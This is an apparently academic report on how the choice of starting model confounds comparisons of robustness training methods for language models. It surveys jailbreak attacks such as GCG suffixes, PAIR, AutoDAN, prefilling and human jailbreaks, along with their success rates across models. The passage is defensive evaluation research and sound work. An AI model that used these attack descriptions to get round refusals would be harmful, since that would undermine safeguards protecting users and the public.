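# Base model choice as a confound in comparisons of robustness training for language models

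## Robustness training and the models it starts from

Robustness training is further training meant to keep a language model refusing harmful requests when people write prompts to get around the refusal. Researchers who propose a method rarely build their own language model. They download a released model, such as Meta's Llama-2-chat or Mistral AI's Mistral-Instruct, apply the method, attack the result and count how often the attacks still work. The downloaded models differ widely before this training begins. Some refuse most harmful requests and resist many attacks, while others answer nearly anything. The final count therefore depends on the model as well as the method. When two teams test two methods on different models, the choice of model becomes a confound, meaning a difference other than the method that also affects the result.

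### Pretrained models and starting models

Developers make a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. A pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies, which makes it usable as an assistant. Safety tuning teaches it to refuse harmful requests. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) describes the common recipe as adding datasets that pair unsafe or adversarial prompts with refusals or safe replies. Developers often mix instruction and safety examples in the same run, and they differ a lot in how much safety tuning they do.

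The phrase "base model" has two meanings in this literature. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) describes fine-tuning "Mistral 7B base", meaning the pretrained model. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell et al., 2026) uses the phrase for a chat model that is already instruction-tuned. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni et al., 2024) uses it both ways. "Pretrained" is also ambiguous, since *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) applies it to six models, including Llama-2-chat and Mistral-Instruct.

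In this report, a pretrained model is one that has learned only to predict text, and a starting model is the checkpoint (the saved set of weights) to which a researcher applies a robustness method, whatever training came before. The exact checkpoint matters because one model name can cover several. For example, Xhonneux and colleagues started from version 0.1 of Mistral-7B-Instruct, and the in-context learning paper started from version 0.3.

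### Attacks and how researchers score them

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. The simplest test is a direct request, with no disguise. A rewritten prompt keeps the harmful aim but changes the wording or framing, sometimes with a second language model doing the rewriting over several rounds. PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and PAP automate this type of attack. An optimized suffix is a string of tokens, often meaningless to people, that a search procedure finds and appends to the request to make a harmful reply more likely. The best-known suffix attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), uses the target model's gradients to guide the search.

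Many papers take their harmful requests from HarmBench, which contains 510 of them, 400 in text alone and 110 that come with an image. They cover areas such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) of an attack $g$ on a model $f$ for a harmful behaviour $y$ as

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big),$$

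where $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the prompts that the attack produces, $f_T(x_i)$ is the model's reply cut off at $T$ tokens, and $c$ is a classifier that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise. With one prompt per request, the average over all requests is simply the share of requests that obtain a harmful answer, so lower is safer. A reply counts as a success if the model clearly tried to comply, even if the code it wrote would not run. Mazeika and colleagues chose this rule to separate a model's safety from its competence. They also found that the reply length $T$, which earlier papers had set in different ways, could by itself move the ASR by up to 30%, and they fixed it at 512 tokens.

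GCG takes a long time to run, so Xhonneux and colleagues tested on only 40 HarmBench requests, and several later papers followed them. Each request therefore accounts for 2.5 percentage points of ASR. Suppose a researcher sends 40 harmful requests to a model in three forms. The direct form obtains 2 harmful answers, the rewritten form 6 and the suffix form 8, which gives ASRs of 5%, 15% and 20%. Some requests succeed in more than one form, and 11 succeed in at least one, so the worst-case ASR is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%. *MIXAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure as "At Least One" ASR, and other authors call it best-of-all. Adding an attack to the set can raise the worst-case ASR but never lower it, so figures from papers with different sets of attacks are hard to compare even on the same model.

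A model that refuses every request has an ASR of zero but is useless. Researchers therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If the model in the example refuses 4 of 40 harmless questions, its over-refusal rate is 10%. A common example is asking how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. *Mistral 7B* (2023) reports that, with safety instructions switched on, Llama 2 Chat 13B declined to answer this question and Mistral-Instruct answered it correctly. Xhonneux and colleagues included nearly the same question in their test of 40 harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues also use XSTest, a set of 250 harmless requests designed to detect over-refusal.

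### The training objective

Most robustness methods are forms of adversarial training: the model learns from attacked inputs that the training procedure generates against it as it learns. The standard statement, which comes from work on image classifiers, is a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in T(x)}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an input from the dataset $D$, $y$ for the output the trainer wants, and $T(x)$ for the set of changes an attacker may make (unrelated to the reply length above). The inner step searches for the change $\delta$ that most increases the loss $\mathcal{L}$. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss under that change.

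Language models need a variant, because a jailbreaker wants a particular kind of harmful answer and has little interest in errors as such. The inner step therefore searches the allowed set for the attacked prompt $\hat{x}$ that makes a chosen harmful answer $\hat{y}$ most probable. The outer step then minimizes a sum of three losses:

$$\underbrace{-\log f_\theta(y\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}.$$

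The toward loss falls as the safe answer $y$, typically a short refusal, becomes more probable under attack. The away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. The utility loss uses ordinary requests $x_u$ with good replies $y_u$ to keep the model from learning to refuse everything. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the combination, with a slightly different away loss, $-\log(1-f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\hat{x}))$. Xhonneux and colleagues tried that version and got a considerably worse trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their own away loss uses the logarithm of the harmful answer's probability, which falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Because this loss can dominate the other two, they added a cut-off to limit it.

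### The main methods

The methods differ mostly in what the inner step may change. R2D2, which Mazeika and colleagues published with HarmBench, uses GCG suffixes. It keeps a pool of 180 attacked prompts, improves a few of them against the current model at each training step, and applies the three losses. Training started from pretrained Mistral-7B and did not use the Zephyr checkpoint. The resulting model is called "Zephyr 7B + R2D2" because the code and utility data came from the Zephyr project.

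Xhonneux and colleagues replaced the suffix search with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which directly changes token embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model converts tokens into. The attack takes ten gradient steps and keeps the changes within a fixed distance. By their count, each attacked example takes about 128 times less computation than in R2D2. The changed embeddings usually match no real text, so the method assumes that resistance to them carries over to attacks made of words. CAPO, from the same paper, keeps the embedding attack but replaces the three losses with a preference loss, which scores the safe and harmful answers relative to their probabilities under the starting model and needs no utility data.

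*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs the model's hidden activations at several layers to elicit a harmful answer and trains the model to refuse anyway. On Llama-2-chat, the paper combines these perturbations with embedding attacks like those in CAT.

In PAP-AT, Dékány and colleagues train on text, using harmful requests that another model has paraphrased by drawing on 40 rewriting strategies. Their main method, MixAT, adds a CAT-style embedding perturbation to the paraphrase in about half of the training cases and to the plain request in the rest. Zhang and colleagues' WARDEN is an add-on to CAT, CAPO or MixAT that leaves the attack unchanged and gives more weight to the attacked examples with the highest loss.

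*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) proposes distributional adversarial training (DAT), which also combines new wording with embedding perturbations. The wording comes from a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful answer to prompts likely to produce it. A penalty keeps the trained model's output on harmless requests close to that of the starting model.

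Unlike the other methods, circuit breakers involve no attacks during training. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, run harmful text through the model and train its internal representations to point in a direction unrelated to the one they had in the starting model. A second loss keeps the representations of harmless text close to those in the starting model. A harmful reply should then break down partway, however the attacker got the model to start it.

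| Method | Starting models in the paper that introduced it |
|---|---|
| R2D2 | Pretrained Mistral-7B |
| CAT | Gemma-1.1-2B-it, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, Zephyr-7B-beta, Llama-2-7B-chat |
| CAPO | The same models except Llama-2-7B-chat |
| LAT | Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
| PAP-AT and MixAT | Zephyr-7B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-32B; for MixAT also Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
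| DAT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Circuit breakers | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct |

No starting model appears in every row.

### How developers tuned the common starting models

Meta safety-tuned Llama-2-chat in three steps, described in *Llama 2* (2023). It first added adversarial prompts, paired with examples of safe answers, to the ordinary instruction tuning. It then trained a separate reward model to score safety and used it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while collecting harder adversarial prompts. Finally, it generated answers with a safety instruction placed before the prompt and trained the model to give such answers without the instruction.

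*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta's developers tracked both how often Llama 3 models broke a safety policy and how often they refused a harmless prompt. The developers collected adversarial prompts and "borderline" ones, which look similar but deserve a helpful answer. They used both kinds in supervised training and in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

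Mistral-Instruct received much lighter tuning. Its developers tuned version 0.1 on public instruction datasets from the Hugging Face website and used no proprietary data, according to *A Comparative Study of Task Adaptation Techniques of Large Language Models* (2025). For guardrails, the Mistral report recommends an optional system prompt, which is a standing instruction to the model. With this prompt, the model declined every harmful question in the developers' test. A researcher who omits the prompt tests the model without that protection.

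Researchers at Hugging Face built Zephyr to be a small model that follows users' intentions well. According to *Zephyr* (2023), they fine-tuned the pretrained Mistral-7B on UltraChat conversations and then applied DPO to UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers judged by an AI system. They emphasize Zephyr's conversation quality, reporting that it beat Llama-2-chat 70B, a model ten times its size, on the MT-Bench chat test. Sheshadri and colleagues used the contrast between the two models to build their training data, sampling harmful answers from Zephyr and refusals from Llama-2-chat.

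Qwen2.5-Instruct comes from Alibaba's Qwen team. For its predecessor, *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes supervised tuning on more than 500,000 examples, with safety as one of seven listed skills. The team then ran two rounds of DPO, the first on a fixed dataset and the second on fresh answers ranked by a reward model. Qwen2.5's recipe may differ.

Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 share a pretrained model, Mistral-7B, so any gap in safety between them must come from what developers did after pretraining. A gap between Zephyr and Llama-2-chat could come from pretraining, tuning or both.

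### What a difference in ASR measures

Let $A(m,s)$ be the ASR that remains after applying method $m$ to starting model $s$. Comparing two methods on a given model requires $A(m_1,s)-A(m_2,s)$, with the same $s$ in both terms. If two papers use different starting models, a reader can only calculate $A(m_1,s_1)-A(m_2,s_2)$ from their results. For example, if one team reports 4% on Llama-2-chat and another reports 12% on Zephyr, the first method may be better, or Llama-2-chat may have had an ASR near 4% before the training. The two published numbers are not enough to tell which.

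The direct remedy is to rerun the older method on the new starting model. Sheshadri and colleagues did this for R2D2 on Llama-2-chat. Few others have, because R2D2 took 6,558 times as much computation as plain refusal training in their experiments, compared with 9 times for LAT. It takes far less computation to download the released R2D2 model and add it to the table unchanged, as Zou and colleagues did beside Mistral-Instruct. If two methods were never run on the same model, the difference in their ASRs reflects both the method and the starting model, and how much each contributes depends on how different the starting models were before training.

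## How much the starting models differ before robustness training

Most papers that propose a robustness method also report the starting model's ASR before robustness training (the undefended ASR), in a table row labelled "no defense", "plain" or "default". The table below collects these rows from the papers that introduced MixAT, WARDEN and DAT. ASRs are percentages, and a dash means the paper gives no figure.

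| Starting model | Tested by | Requests | Direct | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human jailbreaks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 85 | 85 | 97.5 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 82.5 | 77.5 | – | 95 | 87.5 | – |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 80 | 80 | 95 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 80 | 87.5 | – | 95 | 77.5 | – |
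| Llama-2-7B-chat | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 2.5 | 32.5 | – | 5 | 5 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 25 | 47.5 | 67.5 | 22.5 | 82.5 | 90 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zhang and colleagues | 40 | 2.5 | 10 | – | 0 | 7.5 | – |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hu and colleagues | 100 | 33 | 39 | 30 | – | – | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 30 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 97.5 | 100 | 100 |
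| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 15 | 70 | 82.5 | 37.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Hu and colleagues | 100 | 27 | 92 | 45 | – | – | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Dékány and colleagues | 40 | 10 | 70 | 97.5 | 17.5 | 100 | 100 |

The human jailbreaks are prompts that people wrote and shared, with the harmful request pasted in. The worst-case column also covers attacks that the table leaves out: PAP and TAP for Dékány and colleagues, and Best-of-N and inpainting for Hu and colleagues. Best-of-N sends 1,000 copies of a request with scrambled words and random capitals, and inpainting uses prompts written by a diffusion language model.

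Averaged over Zhang and colleagues' four attacks, the attack success rates for the undefended models are 85.6% for Zephyr, 85% for Mistral-Instruct, 11.25% for Llama-2-chat and 5% for Llama-3-Instruct. A method that reduced Zephyr's rate to 20% would remove more than three quarters of the successful attacks, but attacks would still succeed four times as often as they did on Llama-3-Instruct before any robustness training.

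The size of the gap depends on the attack. In Dékány and colleagues' tests, Zephyr's ASR exceeds Llama-3-Instruct's by 67.5 points under AutoDAN, 60 on direct requests, 37.5 under GCG, 30 under PAIR and 17.5 under human jailbreaks. The gap is only 10 points in the worst case, where a request counts as a success if any attack works on it, because at least one attack works on nearly every request for both models. A model's average ASR can also come mostly from one attack. Llama-2-chat averages 11.25%, but GCG succeeds on 32.5% of requests and no other attack in that test succeeds on more than 5%.

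The ranking of models by robustness can change with the attack. Both papers that tested Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3-Instruct found that Qwen2.5-14B answers fewer direct harmful requests, but GCG breaks it more often. Qwen2.5-32B refuses 90% of direct harmful requests, but under PAIR its attack success rate (ASR) is 97.5%, the same as Zephyr's.

### Why the same model gets different figures

Llama-3-8B-Instruct appears three times in the table, with direct-request ASRs of 2.5%, 25% and 33%. The first two come from papers that both used 40 HarmBench requests, and Zhang and colleagues say they followed Dékány and colleagues in this. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 1 request in 40 and 10 in 40. Across direct requests, AutoDAN and GCG, the two papers' figures for the weak models, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct, differ by at most 7.5 points, while those for Llama-3-Instruct differ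 by 22.5 to 37.5 points. The details of the test matter much more for a model that resists some attacks than for a weak model, which nearly any version of an attack breaks.

One of these details is how researchers count several attempts at the same request. The human-jailbreak figures for Llama-3-Instruct are 7.5% and 82.5%, the largest disagreement in the table. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues report human-jailbreak ASRs such as 0.5% and 8.5%. They probably averaged over five jailbreaks for each of 40 requests, because these numbers are possible with 200 attempts but not with 40. Dékány and colleagues' figures are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with counting a request as broken if any jailbreak works. This difference in counting would explain part of the gap for human jailbreaks, but not the gap for direct requests, which neither paper explains.

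For Hu and colleagues the counting rule is explicit. Their "direct" attack samples 1,000 answers to each unchanged request and succeeds if any of them is harmful. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, the chance of at least one in $n$ samples is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With $p=0.001$ and $n=1000$, this is 63%, while a single test would almost always record a refusal for the same request. Their 33% for Llama-3-Instruct therefore measures something different from the 25% that Dékány and colleagues report.

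Attacks with the same name also vary in strength. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR with 20 parallel conversations of three steps each, using Mixtral-8x7B to write the prompts. Hu and colleagues ran one conversation of 20 steps, using Gemma 3 12B. The first setup succeeded on 67.5% of requests against Llama-3-Instruct and 82.5% against Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 30% and 45% for the second. The request sets and judges also differed, so the attack settings may explain only part of the gap.

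The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. When Dékány and colleagues replaced their 40 HarmBench requests with 40 from the harmful part of XSTest, Zephyr's direct-request ASR fell from 85% to 25%, but its ASR under PAIR fell only from 97.5% to 90%. Zephyr evidently refuses many of the XSTest requests when asked directly but complies once an attacker rewrites them. Using 240 HarmBench requests instead of 40 changed the direct-request ASR far less, from 85% to 88.3%.

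The ASRs also come from different judges. Hu and colleagues use StrongREJECT, which scores the harmfulness of a reply from 0 to 1, and count scores above 0.5 as successful attacks. Dékány and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier. A stricter threshold, or a rule that two judges must agree, can only lower the ASR. None of the three papers scored the same replies with both judges, so the size of the judge's effect on the figures in the table is unknown.

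The same is true of chat templates, the fixed markers that separate the user's words from the model's. Dékány and colleagues tested how templates affect general ability. Undefended Llama-3-Instruct scored 73.4% on a set of easy science questions with its template and 79.1% without it. They did not repeat the comparison for ASR, but they did measure how ASR changes with quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. Switching from their default 4-bit weights to full precision changed Zephyr's ASR by up to 15 points, lowering it for some attacks and raising it for others.

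System prompts probably matter most for Mistral-Instruct, which refused every harmful question in its developers' test when it had their safety prompt. Its direct-request ASR in the table is 80% in both papers. This suggests that both teams tested it without that prompt, although their questions also differed from the developers'.

Llama-3-Instruct has a worst-case ASR of 90% in one paper and 100% in another, and an average ASR of 5% in a third, and all three may be accurate. An undefended model's ASR depends on the attacks, requests, counting rule and judge as well as the model. It is useful for interpreting a result after robustness training only if the researcher measured both in the same way.

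### Whether direct refusals predict robustness

Running a full set of attacks takes a lot of compute, so a lighter test of a starting model's robustness would be useful. The test that takes the least compute is to send harmful requests undisguised and count the refusals. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, checked how well this works on 33 open models. They attacked each model with 300 harmful requests and six methods, including GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and human jailbreaks. Together the methods produced 727 prompts per request, or more than 7 million attempts across all models. A request counted as broken if any prompt obtained a reply that both the HarmBench classifier and LlamaGuard 3 flagged as harmful. They call the resulting worst-case ASR the ensemble ASR.

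They compared the full ensemble with three faster tests. The first made the request directly. The second, prefilling, started the model's reply with the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. The third attacked the token embeddings, using a method similar to the one in CAT. On one H100 processor, the full ensemble took about 1,731 seconds per request, direct requests and prefilling took about one second, and the embedding attack took about five.

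Direct requests ranked the models best. Across model families, the Spearman rank correlation between direct ASR and ensemble ASR was 0.94, against 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. To calculate it, one ranks the $n$ models by each measure and takes the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each model. If there are no ties,

$$r_s = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

so that identical orders give 1 and opposite orders give −1. Kendall's $\tau$, which counts pairs of models, was 0.83. Ties aside, this means that direct requests put about 11 pairs in 12 in the right order.

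The linear fit was much worse. Direct ASR was generally below 5%, even though ensemble ASR varied widely, and it rose sharply only for the weakest models, whose ensemble ASR was close to 100%. Among variants of Llama-3-8B, several of which had a direct ASR near zero, the linear correlation was only 0.62. A researcher can therefore use direct refusals to guess which of two models is more robust, but not by how much, because a difference between 1% and 3% on direct requests may go with a large difference under attack.

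Small samples make this harder. If a model answers 2% of harmful requests, a test of 40 requests will record no harmful answers about 45% of the time, while a test of 300 will do so about once in 400 tries. Beyer and colleagues found that direct requests gave the best rankings only with about 50 or more requests, and that the embedding attack did better with fewer. Most of the table above is based on 40 requests, just under that number.

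The high correlation also depends on which models are in the comparison. The 33 models include some very weak ones, such as Zephyr, and some that had already received robustness training, such as Zephyr with CAT and Llama-3-Instruct with circuit breakers. Models that are far apart are easier to rank. For the six starting models that Dékány and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the direct and GCG columns is only about 0.5. Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr are at the bottom in both columns, but the two Qwen models rank ahead of the two Llama models on direct requests and behind them on GCG. Six models and 40 requests are too few to contradict the larger study, but they show the kind of error that is possible even with a correlation of 0.94. Researchers choosing among well-tuned starting models are the most likely to encounter it.

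### Preference optimization and fine-tuning alone

When models refuse equally often but differ under attack, the difference may come from how developers taught them to refuse. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, divided models into two groups. Developers had trained the first group, the Llama-2-chat, Gemma and Starling models, for safety with preference optimization (DPO or reinforcement learning from human feedback). They had trained the second group only by fine-tuning on examples of good answers, including refusals.

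The researchers used GCG to search for a "trigger", a single suffix meant to work on 25 harmful requests at once. This is harder than finding a new suffix for each request. They ran each search for up to 24 hours and repeated it three times per model. Because some models answer harmful requests without any trigger, they measured the increase in ASR:

$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR}=\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with trigger}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without}}\big).$$

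This measure is informative only for models that refuse most plain requests. A model that already answers 85% of them can gain at most 15 points, so it might look robust.

The fine-tuned models refused most plain requests, but the search quickly got them to comply. After 100 steps, attack success had risen by at least 40 points for the fine-tuned models that were tracked and by zero for Llama-2-7B-chat and one of the Starling models. On Llama-2-13B-chat, even the full search raised it by only 4 points on average.

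Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-2-7B on answers written by Llama-2-7B-chat. The resulting model learned to refuse harmful requests, and across five sets of them it gave fewer harmful answers than Starling, which is in the preference-optimized group. But the trigger search overcame its refusals within the first few steps. The model shared Llama-2-chat's pretrained model and imitated its answers, so neither pretraining nor the wording of the refusals can explain why Llama-2-chat resisted the triggers.

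It is less clear that preference optimization was the reason. Meta's developers also used far more data and had people attack the model during development. In one test that held these factors constant, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on a single dataset, once with fine-tuning and once with DPO. Attacks broke the DPO version just as fast as the fine-tuned one. They suggest that the model or the dataset may have been too small for DPO to work well, and leave open which factors make the large preference-optimized models robust.

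Zephyr's developers also used DPO, on preferences about general answer quality, and Zephyr is among the weakest models in the table. This is another reason to doubt that the method matters by itself. What the preferences are about seems to matter more than whether developers use them.

### Later training stages and safety training against one kind of attack

Comparisons between finished models mix the effects of many decisions. Testing successive checkpoints from one developer separates them better. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Risk Under Pressure* for Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released every stage of its training. Tulu 3 starts from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and goes through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths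 problems. They also compared Qwen3-4B with Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a version that received extra reinforcement learning for safety.

The researchers used 200 HarmBench requests and three attacks, with ten steps per request and ten repetitions. The template attack disguises the request using a randomly chosen method, such as a role-play or an encoding.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
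| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 after RLVR | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Tulu 3 was most robust after its first stage. Each later stage made it easier to break with all three attacks, although the change in GCG from DPO to RLVR is within the margin of error. The attacks also took less computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations an attacker needs for a 50% success rate, which for templates fell from 52 trillion after SFT to 26 trillion after RLVR. They suggest, but did not test, that the DPO data contained too few adversarial prompts and that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards did less to reinforce the model's refusals.

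This result is compatible with Meade and colleagues' finding that preference-optimized models are more robust, because the two studies made different comparisons. Meade and colleagues compared models from different developers, some of whom put great effort into safety. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the effect of adding a DPO stage to one developer's model that already refused harmful requests, so their result applies to that recipe. Together, the studies suggest that the name of the last training stage is a poor guide to robustness. The choice of checkpoint also matters when selecting a starting model, because the SFT and final checkpoints of Tulu 3 have the same architecture and pretraining, but their ASRs under templates are 40 points apart.

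In the Qwen3 comparison, extra safety training reduced the ASR under PAIR from 98% to 75%, barely changed it for templates, and raised it under GCG from 36% to 67%. The researchers attribute this to SafeRL having trained on adversarial prompts in natural language, while GCG finds strings of tokens that look nothing like them. This could explain why the training didn't help against GCG, but it doesn't obviously explain why the model got worse. The GCG attack also ran for only 10 steps, compared with the 500 Dékány and colleagues used, so the result concerns how easily the model breaks early in a search. A longer search might narrow the gap.

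The effect also varied by topic. Under the template attack, SafeRL gave fewer harmful answers per unit of computation than the original Qwen3-4B to requests about harassment and misinformation, but more to requests about cybercrime and other illegal activities. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that safety datasets cover some kinds of harm much more thoroughly than others.

### Safety before any safety tuning

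In the table above, all three attacks broke the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on every request within ten steps. This might suggest that all pretrained models have an ASR near 100% and that differences arise later.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, found large differences earlier than that. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models, some on ordinary web text and some on text altered for safety. They rewrote mildly harmful pages to explain the risks, and turned the most harmful pages into moral lessons and into dialogues in which one speaker politely refuses another's dangerous request. They also inserted a special marker into harmful passages to teach the model to recognize them. A model pretrained this way has seen many refusals before any safety tuning begins.

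A pretrained model may continue the text of a request instead of answering it, so Maini and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as the openings of texts to be completed. The ordinary model gave harmful completions for 44% of them, and the safety-pretrained model for 11%. The 44% is much lower than the 100% for pretrained Llama-3.1, but the Llama test used jailbreaks and allowed ten attempts, and this one did neither. A small model may also write text too incoherent to count as harmful, so a harmless completion is weaker evidence of safety than a refusal by a chat model.

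The researchers then gave all their models the same instruction and safety tuning. Every model's ASR on direct harmful requests fell to nearly zero, so by this measure they were equally safe. Next, the researchers fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems unrelated to safety. The ordinary model's ASR rose to 38.8%, while the safety-pretrained model's rose to only 8.4%.

Maini and colleagues also added their changes to the pretraining data one at a time and measured the ASR after the maths fine-tuning. Keeping only the safest web text raised the ASR from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding the rewritten pages brought it to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues to 25.1%, and the moral lessons to 20.0%. The markers account for most of the remaining drop. They infer that a model needs to see harmful subjects treated responsibly, and that removing these subjects leaves it unprepared.

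This experiment used one small model size, and its final test used harmless fine-tuning, not jailbreaks. The result is still relevant to comparisons of robustness methods because those methods are also a form of fine-tuning. Two starting models with the same undefended ASR may respond differently to further training because of pretraining differences that tests of their refusals did not detect.

### Whether "more safety-tuned" is one scale

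Researchers often describe one starting model as more safety-tuned or better aligned than another, which assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale. Under a strict test, one model is safer than another only if its ASR is no higher on any attack and lower on at least one. The usual description is accurate for Llama-3-Instruct compared with Zephyr, Mistral-Instruct and Llama-3.1-Instruct, because it passes this test against all three across the seven attacks in Dékány and colleagues' results. The gaps to Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct are mostly large, and Zhang and colleagues found the same order.

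This doesn't hold for other pairs. Llama-3-Instruct beats Qwen2.5-14B on six attacks but loses on direct requests, by 25% to 15%. That difference is only four requests, though Hu and colleagues found a gap in the same direction with 100. Qwen3-4B and its SafeRL version can't be ranked at all, because each is clearly better than the other against one attack, even though SafeRL would normally be described as the more safety-tuned model.

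"More safety-tuned" can mean that a model refuses more direct requests, that it resists more attacks, that its developers did more safety training, or that its refusals survive further fine-tuning. These properties often go together when models differ as much as Zephyr and Llama-3-Instruct, but not among models that already refuse most direct requests. Researchers therefore can't use a single label for the starting model in place of its undefended ASR under their planned attack. On Qwen2.5-32B, a robustness method can lower the ASR by at most 10 points for direct requests, but by up to 97.5 points under PAIR.

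## When the starting model is a confound and when it changes the effect

The starting model can affect a comparison of two methods in two ways. The comparison is confounded if each method ran on a different model, because part of the gap between the results then comes from the models. Effect modification occurs when the size or direction of the gap depends on the model, so even if both methods ran on the same model, the gap might have been larger, smaller or reversed on another. Running both methods on one model removes the confound but can't reveal effect modification.

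### Definitions

Let $Y(m,s)$ be the ASR that remains after method $m$ on starting model $s$ (written $A(m,s)$ earlier), and let $A$ and $B$ now stand for two methods. Suppose one team runs $A$ on model $s_1$ and another runs $B$ on model $s_2$. Adding and subtracting $Y(B,s_1)$ splits the published gap in two:

$$Y(A,s_1)-Y(B,s_2)=\underbrace{\big[Y(A,s_1)-Y(B,s_1)\big]}_{\text{methods, on } s_1}+\underbrace{\big[Y(B,s_1)-Y(B,s_2)\big]}_{\text{models, under } B}.$$

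The first bracket is the difference between the methods on one model. The second is the difference between the models under one method, and whenever it isn't zero, the comparison is confounded. The second bracket compares the models after training with $B$, so their undefended ASRs help a reader guess the size of the confound but don't determine it. Two models with very different undefended ASRs may have the same ASR after training.

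Effect modification means that $Y(A,s)-Y(B,s)$, measured here in percentage points, changes with $s$.

Some invented figures show how the two can occur separately or together. In the first case there is only a confound:

| ASR after training | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 30% |
| Method B | 15% | 35% |
| A minus B | −5 | −5 |

Method A is 5 points better than Method B on both models. But if A's paper reports results only on Model 2 and B's only on Model 1, the published figures are 30% for A and 15% for B, and A looks 15 points worse. That gap is the 20-point difference between the models minus A's 5-point advantage.

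In the second case there is only effect modification:

| ASR after training | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 20% |
| Method B | 20% | 20% |
| A minus B | −10 | 0 |

Comparing A on Model 1 with B on Model 2 gives a difference of −10 points. This matches A's true lead over B on Model 1, because B leaves both models at 20%. The result would still mislead someone who plans to use Model 2, where the methods tie.

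The third case has both:

| ASR after training | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10% | 40% |
| Method B | 20% | 30% |
| A minus B | −10 | +10 |

Now the same comparison, A on Model 1 against B on Model 2, gives −20. That is twice A's lead on Model 1, and it has the wrong sign for Model 2. With effect modification, there is no single "true" difference between the methods for the published figure to estimate, so a reader has to ask which model the answer is for. Distinguishing the three cases requires all four cells, meaning both methods tested on both models. Two teams working separately usually fill two of them, and a study on one starting model fills one column.

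### What R2D2's original comparisons allow

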